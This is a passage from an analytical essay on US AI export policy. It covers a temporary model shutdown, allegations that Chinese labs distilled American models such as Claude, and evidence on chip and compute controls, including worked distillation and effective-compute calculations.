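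It is harder to tell whether customers then moved. Graylin and Rosenwasser report that Chinese open models rose from under 2 per cent of traffic on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many different models, to about 61 per cent of traffic among the top models in 2026. But the rise began in late 2024, and they were writing less than three weeks after the order, so the order probably explains little of the increase. Chinese models are also much cheaper, and OpenRouter's customers can change models easily. The United Arab Emirates' K2-Think, which they cite as another system built on Qwen, came out in 2025, before the order.

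The order targeted foreign customers, but Anthropic shut off American ones too, so comparing the two groups during the 18 days would not be a useful test. Comparing them over the following months would be better, because foreign companies then had more reason than American ones to fear another order. If foreign customers moved to Chinese models faster than American customers in those months, that would support the argument about trust.

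Lost trust would also help Chinese developers only indirectly. Someone who downloads an open model pays its developer nothing and need not send back any data. The developer gains if some of those users buy its hosted service or report faults, or if their use of the model makes it easier to raise money from investors. These gains take time to produce a better model.

### Eighteen days against a lag of months

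The episode is far too short to show whether denying access slows a rival's research. Eighteen days is about seven per cent of the eight-month lag that CAISI had estimated that spring, and other estimates differed from CAISI's by several months. Even a complete halt to Chinese progress for those 18 days would be hard to detect.

China also had little new to lose. Fable 5 had been public for only three days when it became unavailable, and Anthropic's own rules already excluded Chinese-owned firms. A Chinese laboratory that depended on the model despite those rules should have lost 18 days at most, and probably much less, because it could have switched to another model. The order mainly cut off people in the United States and in countries whose companies Anthropic was willing to serve. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that the loss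 weakened allies' cyber capabilities.

Test results from those weeks are also weak evidence that the order failed. Sivesind reports that GLM-5.2 performed in roughly the same range as Claude at finding certain software flaws, and presents this as something American export controls were meant to prevent. But Z.ai trained the model before the order, under the older chip controls. Finding flaws is also only part of an attack, and CAISI judged GLM-5.2 to be behind American models overall. The result is better evidence of foreign availability, since it supports Anthropic's claim that people could find similar flaws without Fable 5.

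The order's stated purpose was to prevent misuse of a skill the model already had, and an 18-day shutdown could be long enough to do that. If attackers had a working way around the safeguards, each day offline kept them from using the model and gave Anthropic time to build its filter. This would help even if a Chinese model matched Fable 5 by the autumn. The benefit would be small if attackers could do the same work with GPT-5.5, as Anthropic claimed, and no public evidence shows that the shutdown prevented an attack. The shutdown also hurt defenders, who use the same skills to find and repair flaws. CyberScoop reports that Anthropic expected the new filter to flag more harmless requests for coding and debugging.

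A licence requirement for foreigners was an odd way to deal with a faulty safeguard, since it would have left American criminals free to use the same bypass. They lost access only because Anthropic could not tell American users from foreign ones.

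## Training on a rival's model outputs

A rival that can't get a hosted model's weights can still train its own model on the hosted model's answers, a technique called distillation. During 2026, American companies and officials repeatedly accused Chinese developers of doing this on a huge scale. If distillation works well enough, a rival can gain much of the hosted model's capability even if a government keeps the weights from leaving the country.

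### Full probabilities and written answers

Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015), in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*, used the technique to transfer what a large "teacher" network had learned to a smaller "student" that was cheaper to run. A network gives each possible answer *i* a score *z*ᵢ, then converts the scores into probabilities:

*q*ᵢ = exp(*z*ᵢ / *T*) / Σⱼ exp(*z*ⱼ / *T*)

*T*, the temperature, is normally 1, and a higher value evens out the probabilities. Suppose a language model is completing the sentence "She poured the tea into a", and only three words are possible. It scores "cup" at 6, "mug" at 4 and "shoe" at 0. At *T* = 1 the probabilities are 87.9, 11.9 and 0.2 per cent. At *T* = 2 they are 70.5, 25.9 and 3.5 per cent. A student model trained on these probabilities learns that "cup" is the best answer, and also that "mug" is much more reasonable than "shoe".

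Training adjusts the student to make this loss as small as possible:

loss = *α* *T*² *H*(*p*, *q*) + (1 − *α*) *H*(*y*, *q′*)

Here the cross-entropy *H*(*a*, *b*) = −Σᵢ *a*ᵢ log *b*ᵢ measures how badly the probabilities *b* predict *a*. The first term compares the teacher's probabilities *p* with the student's *q*, both at the raised temperature. The second compares the correct answer *y* with the student's probabilities *q′* at a temperature of 1. *α* sets the balance between the two terms, and Hinton and colleagues generally got the best results with most of the weight on the first. Raising the temperature weakens the first term's influence on training, and the factor *T*² compensates for this.

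Hinton and colleagues used handwritten digits to test whether a small network could learn from a large one's outputs. The large network made 67 errors on 10,000 test images, and the small one, trained in the ordinary way, made 146. Training the small network on the large one's probabilities as well reduced its errors to 74. In another test, the researchers removed every 3 from the small network's training images. After they corrected its bias against answering "3", it recognised 98.6 per cent of the 3s in the test. It had learned their shape from the small probabilities that the large network assigned to "3" for images of other digits.

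Anyone who has a model's weights can compute all these probabilities. A hosted model usually returns only text, so a customer has to train the student on written answers:

loss = −Σₜ log *q*(*y*ₜ | *x*, *y*₁, …, *y*ₜ₋₁)

In this formula, *x* is the question and *y*ₜ is the *t*-th token of the teacher's answer. The student is trained on "cup" and learns nothing about "mug". A customer could ask the same question many times and count the replies, but "shoe" would appear in only about one reply in 460.

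A teacher model's written answers can show a student model how to break a problem into steps, which tools to use and how to lay out a program. They don't include the teacher's weights, training data or engineering, or its reasoning if the provider hides it. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) warns that the student may lack the teacher's safeguards too. A developer can also use the teacher without imitating it, by having it grade the student's attempts or write practice questions for reinforcement learning.

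### DeepSeek's own comparison

*DeepSeek-R1* reports the cleanest public test of how much a model can learn from written answers. DeepSeek trained two copies of Qwen2.5-32B, a 32-billion-parameter model from Alibaba. One went through more than 10,000 steps of reinforcement learning on mathematics, programming and science questions. The other had no reinforcement learning and was trained only on about 800,000 examples that DeepSeek had assembled while making R1, roughly three-quarters of them worked reasoning problems. The table shows the percentage of problems each model solved on the first attempt.

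| Test | Student trained by its own trial and error | Student trained on R1's outputs | R1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024, school mathematics contest | 47.0 | 72.6 | 79.8 |
| GPQA Diamond, graduate-level science | 55.0 | 62.1 | 71.5 |
| LiveCodeBench, programming | 40.2 | 57.2 | 65.9 |

Training on outputs closed 78 per cent of the gap between the self-taught student and R1 in mathematics, 66 per cent in programming and 43 per cent in science. Poor training probably doesn't fully explain the self-taught student's low mathematics score, because a team led by ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, later improved the reinforcement learning method and still reached only 50 on AIME with the same base model, though in half as many steps.

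The test overstates what an outsider could get from a hosted American model. DeepSeek owned the teacher model, so it had the complete reasoning and could remove wrong or unreadable answers before training. OpenAI's customers saw only a summary of o1's reasoning. The student model was also about a twentieth the size of R1, and a developer trying to build a frontier model has fewer easy gains available. DeepSeek concluded that distillation was economical and effective, but that going beyond the existing frontier might still require stronger base models and more reinforcement learning.

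### What Anthropic, Washington and Reuters reported

In February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese developers of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. It published more figures in September, attributing campaigns to seven laboratories, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026). The September figures cover different periods, so they can't be used to rank the companies.

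| Developer | Exchanges, as stated in February | Exchanges, as stated in September |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Over 12.1 million in 14 days of July |
| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Over 23 million from May to July |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | No figure reported |
| Alibaba | Not accused | Over 151 million from May to July |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | Not accused | Over 3.4 million in 17 days of June and July |
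| Xiaomi | Not accused | Over 400,000 in 20 days of March and April |

An exchange could be a one-line question or a step in a long programming task, and the counts do not show how many exchanges were used in training or how much they helped. Anthropic said in February that it had identified each lab with high confidence, in some cases with supporting evidence from other companies, but outsiders cannot check its account records. Anthropic also competes with the companies it accuses and campaigns for export controls. The figures are reasonable evidence that Chinese developers wanted Claude's answers, but much weaker evidence of what the developers gained from them.

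The gain from training on a rival's outputs probably varied a lot. Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, a commentary on AI research, describes most distillation as fairly mundane, with developers using a model to clean up and improve data they already have. But a laboratory that has no training process of its own yet for a skill can improve enormously by training on a little data from the leading model.

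On 8 September, the National Security Agency, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency made a stronger claim about six Chinese companies: DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai. The agencies alleged that these companies had extracted billions of tokens from American models since 2024, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge, according to Defense One's *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn* (2026). CyberScoop quotes the agencies as calling distillation "the core—not merely a supplement" of the companies' strategy. China's Ministry of Commerce called the claims "groundless and legally unsound".

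A few billion tokens is tiny compared with the trillions that developers use to train a large model. The agencies could still be right, because a small amount of good material at the end of training can matter more than its size suggests, as DeepSeek's test showed. Whether distillation is the core of the companies' work depends on how much worse their models would be without it, and the published figures measure only how much they took.

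A Reuters review of more than 300 academic papers, patents, company disclosures, job advertisements and government documents found that distillation in China had spread from university experiments into ordinary industrial use (*China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*, The Straits Times, November). In one 2024 project, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from o1, had another OpenAI model translate them, and used the resulting 10,750 Chinese and English examples to further train an Alibaba model. Alibaba researchers described using GPT-4 and GPT-4o to produce training material in languages other than Chinese. In a February 2026 paper, researchers including some from the food-delivery company Meituan used GPT-4o to write plans for coordinating AI agents on programming problems.

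These records are more convincing than an accusation because the researchers describe the work themselves. The projects are rather modest, with a team using a few thousand answers to improve a smaller model at one kind of task. A company that secretly built its flagship model on Claude's answers probably wouldn't publish a paper about it, so the review can't show how common that is. The government documents encourage distillation as a way to make AI cheaper for Chinese factories, but contain no instruction to distil American models.

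### Kimi K3

Moonshot AI introduced Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026. Within a week Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, wrote that the government had information that Moonshot had distilled Anthropic's Fable model to develop K3. NDTV's *US Alleges China's Moonshot Used Anthropic To Build Powerful AI* quotes his statement, which did not disclose that information. Kratsios also alleged that Moonshot had obtained restricted Nvidia chips. If true, that could explain some of K3's strength apart from any distillation.

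The best-known public evidence is that K3 sometimes identified itself as Claude. Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, sampled K3's answers and found that it did so in a significant share of them, according to The Insider's *Белый дом обвинил китайских создателей самой мощной открытой ИИ-модели Kimi K3*. This suggests that K3's training data contained text written by Claude. It does not show whether Moonshot collected the text from Anthropic's service or picked it up from the web, where people post many conversations with Claude, or whether Fable was the model that wrote it.

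The dates make Fable an unlikely source for most of K3. The public had been able to use Fable 5 for only about 18 days when K3 came out, because of the June shutdown. A pseudonymous commentator quoted by NDTV claimed that Moonshot was already testing K3 in April or May. Even if that is right, Moonshot could have added Fable's answers in a late round of fine-tuning. Many of the 23 million exchanges that Anthropic attributes to Moonshot must have been with other Claude models, because the exchanges began in May, before Fable was public.

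Moonshot denies that distillation explains K3's performance. It told a Chinese newspaper in July that the gains came from its own changes to the model's architecture, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*. Shen (2026) reports in *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3* that some outside researchers also pointed to K3's technical innovations and to the lack of published evidence against it.

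Moonshot and Kratsios could both be partly right. A better architecture helps a network learn more from the same data or run faster, while distilled examples affect what it learns. How much of K3's ability came from Claude is unknown. To find out, someone would have to retrain K3 without the disputed examples and compare the results. Moonshot has the records and hardware to do this but would have little reason to publish an embarrassing result, and American officials can't run the test from outside.

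### Whether answers can stand in for weights

Controls on model weights, like the American rule of January 2025, would stop a developer from transferring the weights but not a customer from paying for the model's outputs. Anthropic argues that distillation, which is training one model on another's outputs, undermines export controls, and that observers then mistake the resulting Chinese progress for proof that the controls have failed. An American official told Reuters that Washington considers industrial-scale distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap.

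If the official is right, the eight-month lag that CAISI estimated depends partly on continued access to American models. Without that access, Chinese developers would have been further behind, and the chip controls would be slowing their independent progress more than the lag suggests. Two people familiar with Chinese developers told Reuters that distillation was only one factor, along with engineering, algorithms, data and model design. In *How to Stop China from Freeriding on American AI*, Fedasiuk (2026) supports action against the companies but agrees that distillation is only one factor. He attributes R1's efficiency mainly to a change in reinforcement learning, and expects that ending distillation would slow Chinese progress without stopping it.

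Distillation also gives a rival less than stolen weights would, because the weights would provide all of the model's skills at full strength. The campaigns Anthropic described in February concentrated on programming, reasoning and the use of software tools, and a model trained on answers in those areas may not improve in others.

A developer that relies on distillation also has to wait for better teacher models. Anthropic says that when it released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its requests to that model within 24 hours. The Shanghai researchers warned that relying too much on distillation could leave developers dependent on other people's breakthroughs. Kratsios similarly argued in April that abilities acquired this way might not last as American companies got better at detecting the practice, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale"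 campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). However, a developer can use a teacher's answers to get started and then switch to reinforcement learning on questions whose answers a program can check, where the teacher's ability no longer sets the limit.

Distillation also leaves most of the computing to be done. Suppose DeepSeek's 800,000 examples averaged 5,000 tokens each, for a total of 4 billion tokens. At $15 per million tokens, that much text would cost $60,000, which any serious laboratory can afford. But Alibaba had already trained the base model on 18 trillion tokens, 4,500 times as many. Distillation saves much of the experimenting that follows base training but almost none of the base training itself, so a country without enough chips to train strong base models could not use it to catch up.

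The most direct evidence of dependence is a delay at Z.ai. The company had planned to release its GLM-5.5 model in November 2026 but missed the date, partly because American companies' safeguards against distillation had become more effective, according to an anonymous source in The Business Times. The source expected completion by the end of the year at best, and in early 2027 or later if new American restrictions on computing took hold. This is one of the few reports in these cases of a specific Chinese project being delayed because something was withheld. But it is one person's account, and ordinary difficulties with a model four times the size of its predecessor may also have contributed. In the meantime, Z.ai released GLM-5.4, a smaller model with a new design that the company says performs as well as much larger ones.

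### Defences, sanctions and the Entity List

So far, only the companies' own defences have had a measured effect. Anthropic has tightened its checks on some types of account, blocked suspicious requests and changed its service to make the answers less useful for training. In October it said that early results showed distillers getting 90 to 99 per cent less data and extracting 10 to 100 times less reasoning. The changes slightly inconvenienced legitimate customers. Some had to update their software, and the filters could block harmless requests in fewer than 0.1 per cent of cases.

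A 99 per cent cut could still leave a rival with substantial training data. Anthropic's September counts add up to about 190 million exchanges, and 1 per cent of that is 1.9 million, more than twice the number of examples in DeepSeek's test. But one usable example of a long programming task may take many exchanges, and each example is worth less if the reasoning is missing. The counts are also Anthropic's own and cover only its product, and a blocked developer can turn to another company's model.

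OpenAI, Google and Anthropic began sharing information about suspected copying in April through an industry body, the Frontier Model Forum, according to The Insider. Competitors that agree on which customers to refuse risk breaking antitrust law, so the laboratories have asked Congress for legal protection. The Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* proposes granting that protection only to companies that agree to release capable open-weight models on a regular schedule. Those releases would give foreign customers an American alternative to Chinese open models, but they would also give anyone distilling the released models their weights, and with them the full output probabilities that a hosted service withholds.

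The State Department has also told its diplomats to raise distillation with foreign governments, according to TechRadar, and Commerce officials discussed it with Chinese regulators in Chengdu in July. The Chinese side defended distillation as a standard technique and said it was open to acting against intellectual property theft, but made no firm commitment. The dispute is partly over what counts as theft. Distillation is not illegal in itself, and American laboratories routinely do it with their own models. OpenAI and Anthropic forbid customers to train competing models on their outputs, with some exceptions, but breaking a company's terms is not automatically theft.

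Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wrote on 23 July that sanctions and Entity List designations would be "on the table" for companies whose covert distillation amounted to theft. Fedasiuk wants the government to punish the fraud used to get access, but not distillation itself, because anyone who can read a model's answers can train on them. In *US says China's Moonshot stole from Anthropic*, Semafor's technology editor objects that software can't be stopped at the border and that strengthening one's own defences is better protection.

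The Commerce Department does not appear to have put any Chinese laboratory on the Entity List for distillation by early December 2026. A government committee approved DeepSeek for listing in 2025, but the department held back to avoid raising tensions with Beijing, according to The Straits Times' *US holds off blacklisting China’s DeepSeek* (2026). In November the department listed the Singapore company Megaspeed and six others because of the risk that advanced chips would reach unauthorised users, according to Qazinform's *U.S. blacklists Nvidia-linked Megaspeed* (2026).

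Putting a company on the Entity List might do little to stop distillation, because Anthropic already refuses to serve Chinese-owned firms and a model's reply may not count as an export. BIS listed Zhipu in January 2025, citing its help to the Chinese military. Eighteen months later, by Anthropic's count, Zhipu was still collecting about 200,000 exchanges with Claude a day.

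## Controls on chips and computing power

A developer that trains its model on Claude's answers still needs chips to do the training. People who doubt that governments can control software therefore usually propose controlling computing power, or compute, instead. Chips can't be copied like files, and few companies can supply advanced ones. A handful of firms, led by Nvidia, design the most advanced AI chips. TSMC, a Taiwanese company, manufactures most of them, using lithography machines that only the Dutch company ASML can make.

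### Equipment before chips

Flynn, who in 2020 opposed new controls on AI software, expected controls on chipmaking equipment to work well. American firms had 47 per cent of the world market for this equipment, Japanese firms 30 per cent and Dutch firms 17 per cent, so three friendly governments could cut off nearly the whole supply. The machines are hard to smuggle because they are large and rare, and building them takes decades of production experience. Existing restrictions had kept Chinese factories a generation or two behind without prompting China to build much equipment of its own.

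Flynn thought that controlling the chips first would backfire. If Chinese buyers cannot get American chips, but Chinese factories can still import the machines to make them, the control sends those buyers to the Chinese factories. His example is the Chinese supercomputer Sunway TaihuLight. By his account, export controls stopped Intel from supplying its Xeon processors, so the builders used a Chinese processor instead. TaihuLight then became the world's fastest computer for two years. Hundreds of millions of dollars went to China's chip industry instead of to Intel.

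Flynn dates the refusal to 2016, but TaihuLight already led the world ranking in June of that year. The well-documented refusal came in early 2015 and concerned Intel chips for an upgrade to a different machine, Tianhe-2. TaihuLight's designers had built an earlier supercomputer from Chinese processors in 2011, so they had probably begun work on TaihuLight before the refusal. Tianhe-2's upgrade was planned for 2015, but the upgraded machine did not enter the ranking until 2018, with Chinese chips. The control therefore seems to have delayed one machine by as much as three years while another Chinese machine took first place. The case still supports Flynn's point about substitution, but the Chinese processor was not simply a response to the ban.

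The October 2022 US rule, described in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Export Controls on Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2023), restricted advanced chips and the equipment for making them at the same time, rather than in Flynn's order. Japan and the Netherlands, which together sold as much equipment as the United States in Flynn's figures, introduced matching controls only during 2023. Chinese factories stocked up on equipment in the meantime, and in the third quarter of that year they accounted for 46 per cent of ASML's machine sales.

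*Where the Chips Fall*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, finds two other weaknesses in the 2022 rule. The rule's drafters underestimated how far a developer could get by using large numbers of weaker chips, and they relied too much on limiting how fast chips exchange data. Nvidia responded with the A800 and H800, which calculated as fast as its best chips but exchanged data more slowly, and sold them legally in China until BIS tightened the rule in October 2023. Huawei brought out a phone with a 7-nanometre processor made by the Chinese company SMIC, although the rule was meant to hold Chinese factories at about 14 nanometres. SMIC made the processor on older lithography machines by exposing the same layer several times, which is slower and spoils more chips.

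It is hard to say whether Flynn's order would have worked better. Controlling equipment alone would have given Huawei less of a captive market for its AI chips. But Chinese laboratories could have kept buying Nvidia's best products for years while the equipment controls took effect, just when large language models were taking off.

### Effective compute

To compare withholding chips with withholding methods, it helps to measure both in the same unit:

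effective compute = physical compute × algorithmic efficiency

If a new method lets a developer train an equally good model with a third of the operations, each of its chips can do the training work that three did before. If efficiency grows by a factor *g* every year, keeping all new methods secret for *t* years gives a developer the same advantage as having *gᵗ* times as much compute. A developer with *k* times as many chips as its rival has a lead equal to ln *k* / ln *g* years of algorithmic progress.

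A common estimate of *g*, from a 2024 study by Ho and colleagues, is about 3. *The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on how governments could lose the ability to restrain advanced AI, cites estimates from 3 to 60. The table gives both quantities for three values of *g*.

| Yearly gain in efficiency | Six months of secrecy is worth | A tenfold lead in chips equals |
|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 1.7 times the compute | 2.1 years of progress |
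| 6 times | 2.4 times the compute | 1.3 years of progress |
| 60 times | 7.7 times the compute | about 7 months of progress |

Six months of secrecy would match a tenfold lead in chips only if software efficiency grew a hundredfold every year. On these assumptions, a government that could choose between the two should choose the lead in chips. Six months is also a generous estimate, because a country's developers would have to keep every improvement from leaking for that long, even though engineers change jobs and rivals often find the same idea themselves.

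But rapid progress weakens both advantages over time. At sixfold yearly gains, a rival with a tenth of the chips can do after 16 months what the leader did at the start. The leader will also have advanced by then, so the control may preserve a technological edge, but it does much less to stop a rival from gaining a particular dangerous capability. *The Closing Window* points out that a limit on training compute would have to keep falling as methods improved, and that controlling compute would probably become infeasible if a single consumer chip were enough for training.

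### Whether a published method helps everyone equally

The table is based on the assumption that a method multiplies everyone's compute by the same factor. If that were true, publishing the method would leave the ratio between two developers' compute unchanged, however many chips each had.

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tested this assumption on language models. Ho and colleagues had estimated that better algorithms made training 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. To find where the gain had come from, the researchers took a small modern model, replaced one component at a time with an older version, and measured how much more compute each altered model needed to reach the same performance. Most components made a difference of less than a factor of two, and together the components accounted for less than a factor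 of ten.

The researchers then trained two kinds of network at many sizes. An LSTM, the older kind, reads a text one word at a time and keeps a running summary. A transformer, which Google researchers described in 2017, can compare all the words with each other at once. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the transformer to reach a modest level of performance and 29 times as much to reach a higher one, so the transformer's advantage grew with scale.

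A second change came from DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, where researchers found in 2022 that developers had been building models too large for the amount of text they trained them on. Correcting this balance also helps large models much more than small ones, for which it makes little difference. Gundlach and colleagues extrapolated the effects of both changes to the largest models of 2023 and concluded that, on a logarithmic scale, the two made up 88 per cent of the improvement the team could account for.

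Chip controls can reduce what a rival gains from published research, because some methods help more at larger scale. Suppose the leader has ten times the rival's compute, and both adopt a published method that multiplies effective compute by 10 at the leader's scale and by 5 at the rival's. The rival is better off than before, but the leader's advantage in effective compute grows from 10 times to 20 times (10 × 10 / 5).

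The size of this effect between real competitors is uncertain. The largest transformer in the experiments had 29 million parameters, about 1/450 the size of the Llama model that Chinese army researchers used for ChatBIT, so the figures for 2023 depend on a long extrapolation. A leading Chinese laboratory also works at a scale much closer to OpenAI's than to that of these experiments, so the gap in benefit between the two should be smaller than the gap between either of them and a university.

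The study also casts doubt on the yearly growth rate. The compute used to train notable models grew about fourfold a year. If better methods help more at larger scale, some of the apparent steady progress in algorithms came from this growth in compute. A rival whose supply of chips had stopped growing might then gain much less than a factor of three each year, and would need more than 2.1 years to make up for a tenfold disadvantage.

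Konstantin Pilz, Lennart Heim and Nicholas Brown explain in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023) why efficiency can help both sides even without any effect of scale. If efficiency tripled annually, a model that costs $100 million to train today would cost about $11 million in two years, so many more developers could afford one. They call this the access effect. They also describe a performance effect, in which a leader that still had $100 million to spend could by then train a model that would have cost $900 million under the old methods. The leader therefore tends to discover new capabilities first, and others get them later and more cheaply. If a capability has a ceiling, as encryption does once keys are long enough, the leader's extra compute eventually brings no further gain.

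Restricting chips could also slow a rival by making it harder to invent methods of its own. In *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, Barnett (2025) looked at 36 improvements used in Meta's Llama 3 or in DeepSeek-V3, the model R1 was built on. He used the original paper for each improvement to estimate how much compute its experiments took. About half would have been possible with no more than eight H100s, the Nvidia chip that was standard for training large models in 2023 and 2024. The Google team had tested the transformer on a single machine with eight much older chips. A quarter of the improvements needed hardly any operations because they were faster ways of doing the same calculation, though testing some of them took a large cluster.

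Barnett concludes that American chip controls are unlikely to slow the rate of algorithmic progress in rival states. However, he counted only published experiments, and a laboratory may run many failed ones for each success. He also left out most of the later work of checking that an idea still helps at full scale. The computing power needed to develop a new method is also rising, and if the trend continued, the typical method would need about 1,000 H100s by 2028. Large Chinese companies could easily find that many for one project, but they might struggle to find enough for dozens at once.

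His catalogue also shows roughly how much DeepSeek owed to public research. Of the 17 improvements he recorded for DeepSeek-V3, DeepSeek had developed five, and the other 12 came from outside the company. The true outside share may be higher, since developers tend to cite their own work.

### DeepSeek's chips and costs

DeepSeek-V3 became famous for its low training cost. The company's technical report of December 2024 states that training took 2.788 million chip-hours on a cluster of 2,048 H800s, or $5.576 million at an assumed rent of $2 an hour. That figure excludes earlier research and trial runs, as stated in the report, and it also excludes salaries. The rent is notional because the company's parent, a hedge fund, owned the chips. The later reinforcement learning that turned V3 into R1 and an experimental version of R1 cost another $294,000, counted the same way.

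SemiAnalysis estimated in January 2025 that DeepSeek had access to about 50,000 Nvidia chips of the H100's generation, including weaker versions made for China. DeepSeek has not confirmed this. If the estimate is roughly right, the V3 cluster was a small part of the computing power the company used for research.

Training Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, an open model of similar ability released five months before DeepSeek's V3, took 30.8 million hours on H100s, 11 times as many GPU hours as V3. Much of the difference comes from V3's mixture-of-experts design, which uses only 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters for each token. Meta deliberately chose a simpler design that uses every parameter, so the comparison overstates DeepSeek's advantage over leading American developers. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued in January 2025 that V3 was about as good as American models seven to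 ten months older and that its cost was roughly in line with the normal decline in training costs. Amodei supports chip controls and competes with DeepSeek, but his claim fits the estimates of yearly efficiency gains.

One control left the H800 with slow links between chips. DeepSeek's engineers reserved 20 of the 132 processing units on each chip, about 15 per cent, to manage the flow of data between chips, then arranged the work so that calculation and communication overlapped. Users of the unrestricted H100 also lose some capacity to communication, so the control itself caused a loss of less than 15 per cent. Keeping the loss so small took skilled programming, and DeepSeek then published the technique.

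Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek's founder, told a Chinese interviewer in July 2024 that money had never been the company's problem, but that the ban on advanced chips was. He also estimated that the best Chinese developers needed about four times as much compute as the best foreign ones to get the same result. He thought half of that disadvantage came from model design and training, and half from poorer use of data. If efficiency triples each year, a fourfold gap equals about 15 months of progress. His figure was a rough impression, and an executive who wants more chips has reason to stress the shortage. But it suggests that Chinese laboratories had not matched the efficiency of the best foreign ones despite reading the same papers.

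Two later pieces of evidence also point to a shortage. In August 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that DeepSeek had tried to train its next model on Huawei's Ascend chips, as Chinese officials had encouraged it to, but failed because of technical problems. It went back to Nvidia chips for training, and the new model was late. In December, in its paper on the V3.2 model, DeepSeek said the model had narrower knowledge of the world than the leading American models because it was trained with less compute. DeepSeek has little reason to invent a lack of compute, although that explanation is more flattering than bad engineering.

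### How much compute China has

Pilz, Heim and two colleagues compiled data on 500 large AI computing clusters and estimated that in March 2025 the United States had about 75 per cent of their total performance and China about 15 per cent. The dataset covered perhaps a tenth to a fifth of the world's AI compute, and Chinese owners had good reason to hide their clusters, so the five-to-one ratio is approximate.

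At threefold yearly gains, a fivefold lead equals about a year and a half of progress. Yet CAISI put Chinese models only about eight months behind in 2026, which implies a roughly twofold lead. Several things could explain the difference. American companies use many of their chips to serve customers, so a country's total computing power differs from the size of its largest training run. Distillation may have closed part of the gap, or Chinese methods may have improved. A count of clusters in China also misses some of the chips Chinese developers use.

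Some of those chips were smuggled. The Center for a New American Security, another Washington think tank, estimated in 2025 that smugglers had brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand advanced AI chips into China the year before, with 140,000 as its best guess. The total is very uncertain, but individual cases are better established. CSIS's *Insight into the U.S. Semiconductor Export Controls Update* mentions accusations that the Chinese AI company SenseTime bought banned components through intermediaries. Tom's Hardware's *New US rules aim to close loophole, restrict Chinese firms’ remote access* reports that B300s, among Nvidia's most powerful chips, turned up in a data centre used by China Telecom.

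Renting chips was easier, and for a long time it seemed to be legal. The voice-recognition company iFlyTek was on the Entity List but rented A100s through third parties, according to CSIS. Dylan Patel of SemiAnalysis said in ChinaTalk's *EMERGENCY EDITION*, recorded in January 2025, that TikTok's owner ByteDance was a top customer of the American cloud providers Oracle and Google. He also said Malaysia had been adding about three gigawatts of data-centre capacity over a few years, as much as Meta had worldwide at the start of 2024, and that much of it was for ByteDance and other Chinese companies.

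American policy on legal sales has changed several times. For much of 2024 and early 2025, the best Nvidia chip that Chinese companies could legally buy was the H20, which Nvidia designed to fall below the limits. In December 2025 President Trump said he would let approved Chinese customers buy the H200, with a quarter of the proceeds going to the US government, and in January 2026 BIS began to consider such sales case by case. By BIS's performance measure, the H200 is nearly seven times as powerful as the H20. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* warns that the sales would help China develop better frontier models and that the new licence conditions would be hard to enforce.

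The Chinese government then discouraged companies from buying chips that the United States had approved for sale. In 2025 Chinese regulators had already urged companies to avoid the H20 and told the largest ones to stop ordering another Nvidia chip made for China. In January 2026 Reuters reported that customs officials had told agents the H200 was not permitted. Later that month it reported that the government had approved a first batch for a few large companies. China's restrictions make it harder to measure the effect of the American controls. If a Chinese laboratory lacked an H200 because its own government had blocked the purchase, the shortage was partly China's choice, although the government might have allowed the purchase if it had trusted the supply.

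China's own output of AI chips remains much smaller than Nvidia's. Bloomberg reported in September 2025 that Huawei planned to make about 600,000 of its leading 910C chips in 2026, around twice as many as in 2025. Each has roughly four-fifths of the peak speed of an Nvidia H100, so the planned output would equal about 480,000 H100s. The Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, projected in December 2025 that Huawei's chips would provide only about 4 per cent as much computing power in 2026 as Nvidia's. Both figures are forecasts, and the Council's projection appeared in an argument for keeping the controls.

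Huawei also got much of its earlier supply from abroad. TSMC made perhaps two million or more of the main pieces for Huawei's AI chips before it stopped the orders in late 2024, apparently without knowing the customer was acting for Huawei. The supply of chips that Chinese companies could buy in 2025 was therefore weak evidence that Chinese factories could make enough. The controls on chipmaking equipment, and on the fast memory that AI chips need, limit Chinese production more directly.

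### Whether the shortage helped or hurt

On one reading, the controls are working. Chinese developers say chips are their main constraint, at least one major project ran late when its engineers tried to do without Nvidia's chips, and Huawei cannot yet make enough replacements. Chinese companies would presumably not smuggle chips at a premium or build data centres in Malaysia if they could get all they wanted at home. These facts suggest that the controls have raised costs, caused some delay and perhaps narrowed use.

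Others argue that the shortage led Chinese companies to use compute more efficiently. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) distinguishes improvements to language models that help only with a great deal of compute from those that help at any scale, and argues that even the strictest controls could not stop progress because the second kind would remain. It cites DeepSeek-V3 as an example. The 15 per cent workaround on the H800 is another example, since nobody would have needed it without the 2022 rule. But every developer saves money by using less compute, so DeepSeek would probably have looked for many of the same savings even with unlimited chips, and much of V3's low cost came from a design that others had been publishing on for years.

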